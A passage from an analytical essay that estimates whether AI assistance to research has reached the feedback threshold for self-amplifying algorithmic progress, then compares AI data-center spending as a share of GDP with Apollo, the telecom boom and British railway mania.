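Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises 1%, $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $k$ is the number of index points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (one unit of natural logarithm). They estimate $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, and $k$ at about 6.5. Each point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

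The best available estimate is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Even if the fourfold gain since then is real, it works out to a factor of $4^{1/16} = 1.09$ per point, which makes the product in the formula about 0.56. In the model, feedback of that strength makes algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast, or $1/(1-0.56)$, as they would from growth in outside inputs alone, but progress slows if those inputs stop growing.

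I would treat "not yet" as a reasonable guess rather than a finding. The estimate of $r$ uses a 2024 study in which algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold growth a year. With the same growth in research effort, that would raise $r$ to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which pushes the threshold back up. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%.

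In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI development can cross the threshold for self-amplification before anyone sees progress accelerate, then fall back below it as research becomes harder. Companies that share improvements can also sustain self-amplification together even if none could alone, so a calculation that covers only Anthropic could miss it.

Computing power could remain a bottleneck in either case. Gundlach's experiments suggest that better algorithms work only in ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if so, capability eventually stagnates when training compute stops growing, no matter how many algorithms AI discovers. But if AI can get around that bottleneck, the rate of progress could change lastingly, even after spending levels off. No earlier technology in the table had a comparable prospect.

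### Share of the economy

The shares below are one year's spending divided by the same year's GDP in the country where the surge was centred.

| Surge | Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1966 | 0.5% |
| American telecom networks | 2000 (peak) | 1.2% |
| AI data centers | 2025 | 1.4% |
| AI data centers | 2026 (planned) | about 2.3% |
| AI data centers | 2027 (forecast) | 3.1% |
| British railways | 1847 (peak) | about 7% |

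The telecom figure and the AI figures for 2025 and 2027 come from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). Slok is chief economist of the investment company Apollo Global Management, which has agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease AI hardware to SpaceX. The 2026 AI figure is the 2025 figure increased in line with planned capex, assuming that GDP grows 5% before adjusting for inflation. The figure for the Apollo space programme multiplies the programme's share of NASA's budget by NASA's share of federal spending and by federal spending's share of GDP, which was about 17% at the time. The railway figure is a common historical estimate, but national income in the 1840s is hard to measure.

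AI is therefore already a bigger commitment than Apollo or the telecom boom, but not the biggest on record. Goswami considers Britain's railway mania similar in scale, though by this measure it was about three times as large as AI in 2026. American spending on wartime aircraft peaked at 10% of the size of the pre-war economy, but that was a smaller share of the much larger wartime economy. The AI shares are somewhat too high because they include data centers abroad and capital spending unrelated to AI.

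A surge's size is a poor predictor of what happens to the technology. Apollo was the smallest surge in the table and ended in the clearest reversion, while the larger telecom boom left a network that people still use. Size matters more for how long spending can keep growing. If AI capex reached 3.1% of GDP in 2027 and then kept growing 1.75-fold a year, the rate planned for 2026, it would reach nearly 9% of GDP by 2029.

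The consensus among financial analysts is instead that capex will stay at roughly 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, growing only about as fast as the economy. But they were too cautious in both 2024 and 2025, when they began the year expecting growth of around 20% and it exceeded 50%. If they are right this time, the surge will end in a plateau in 2027.
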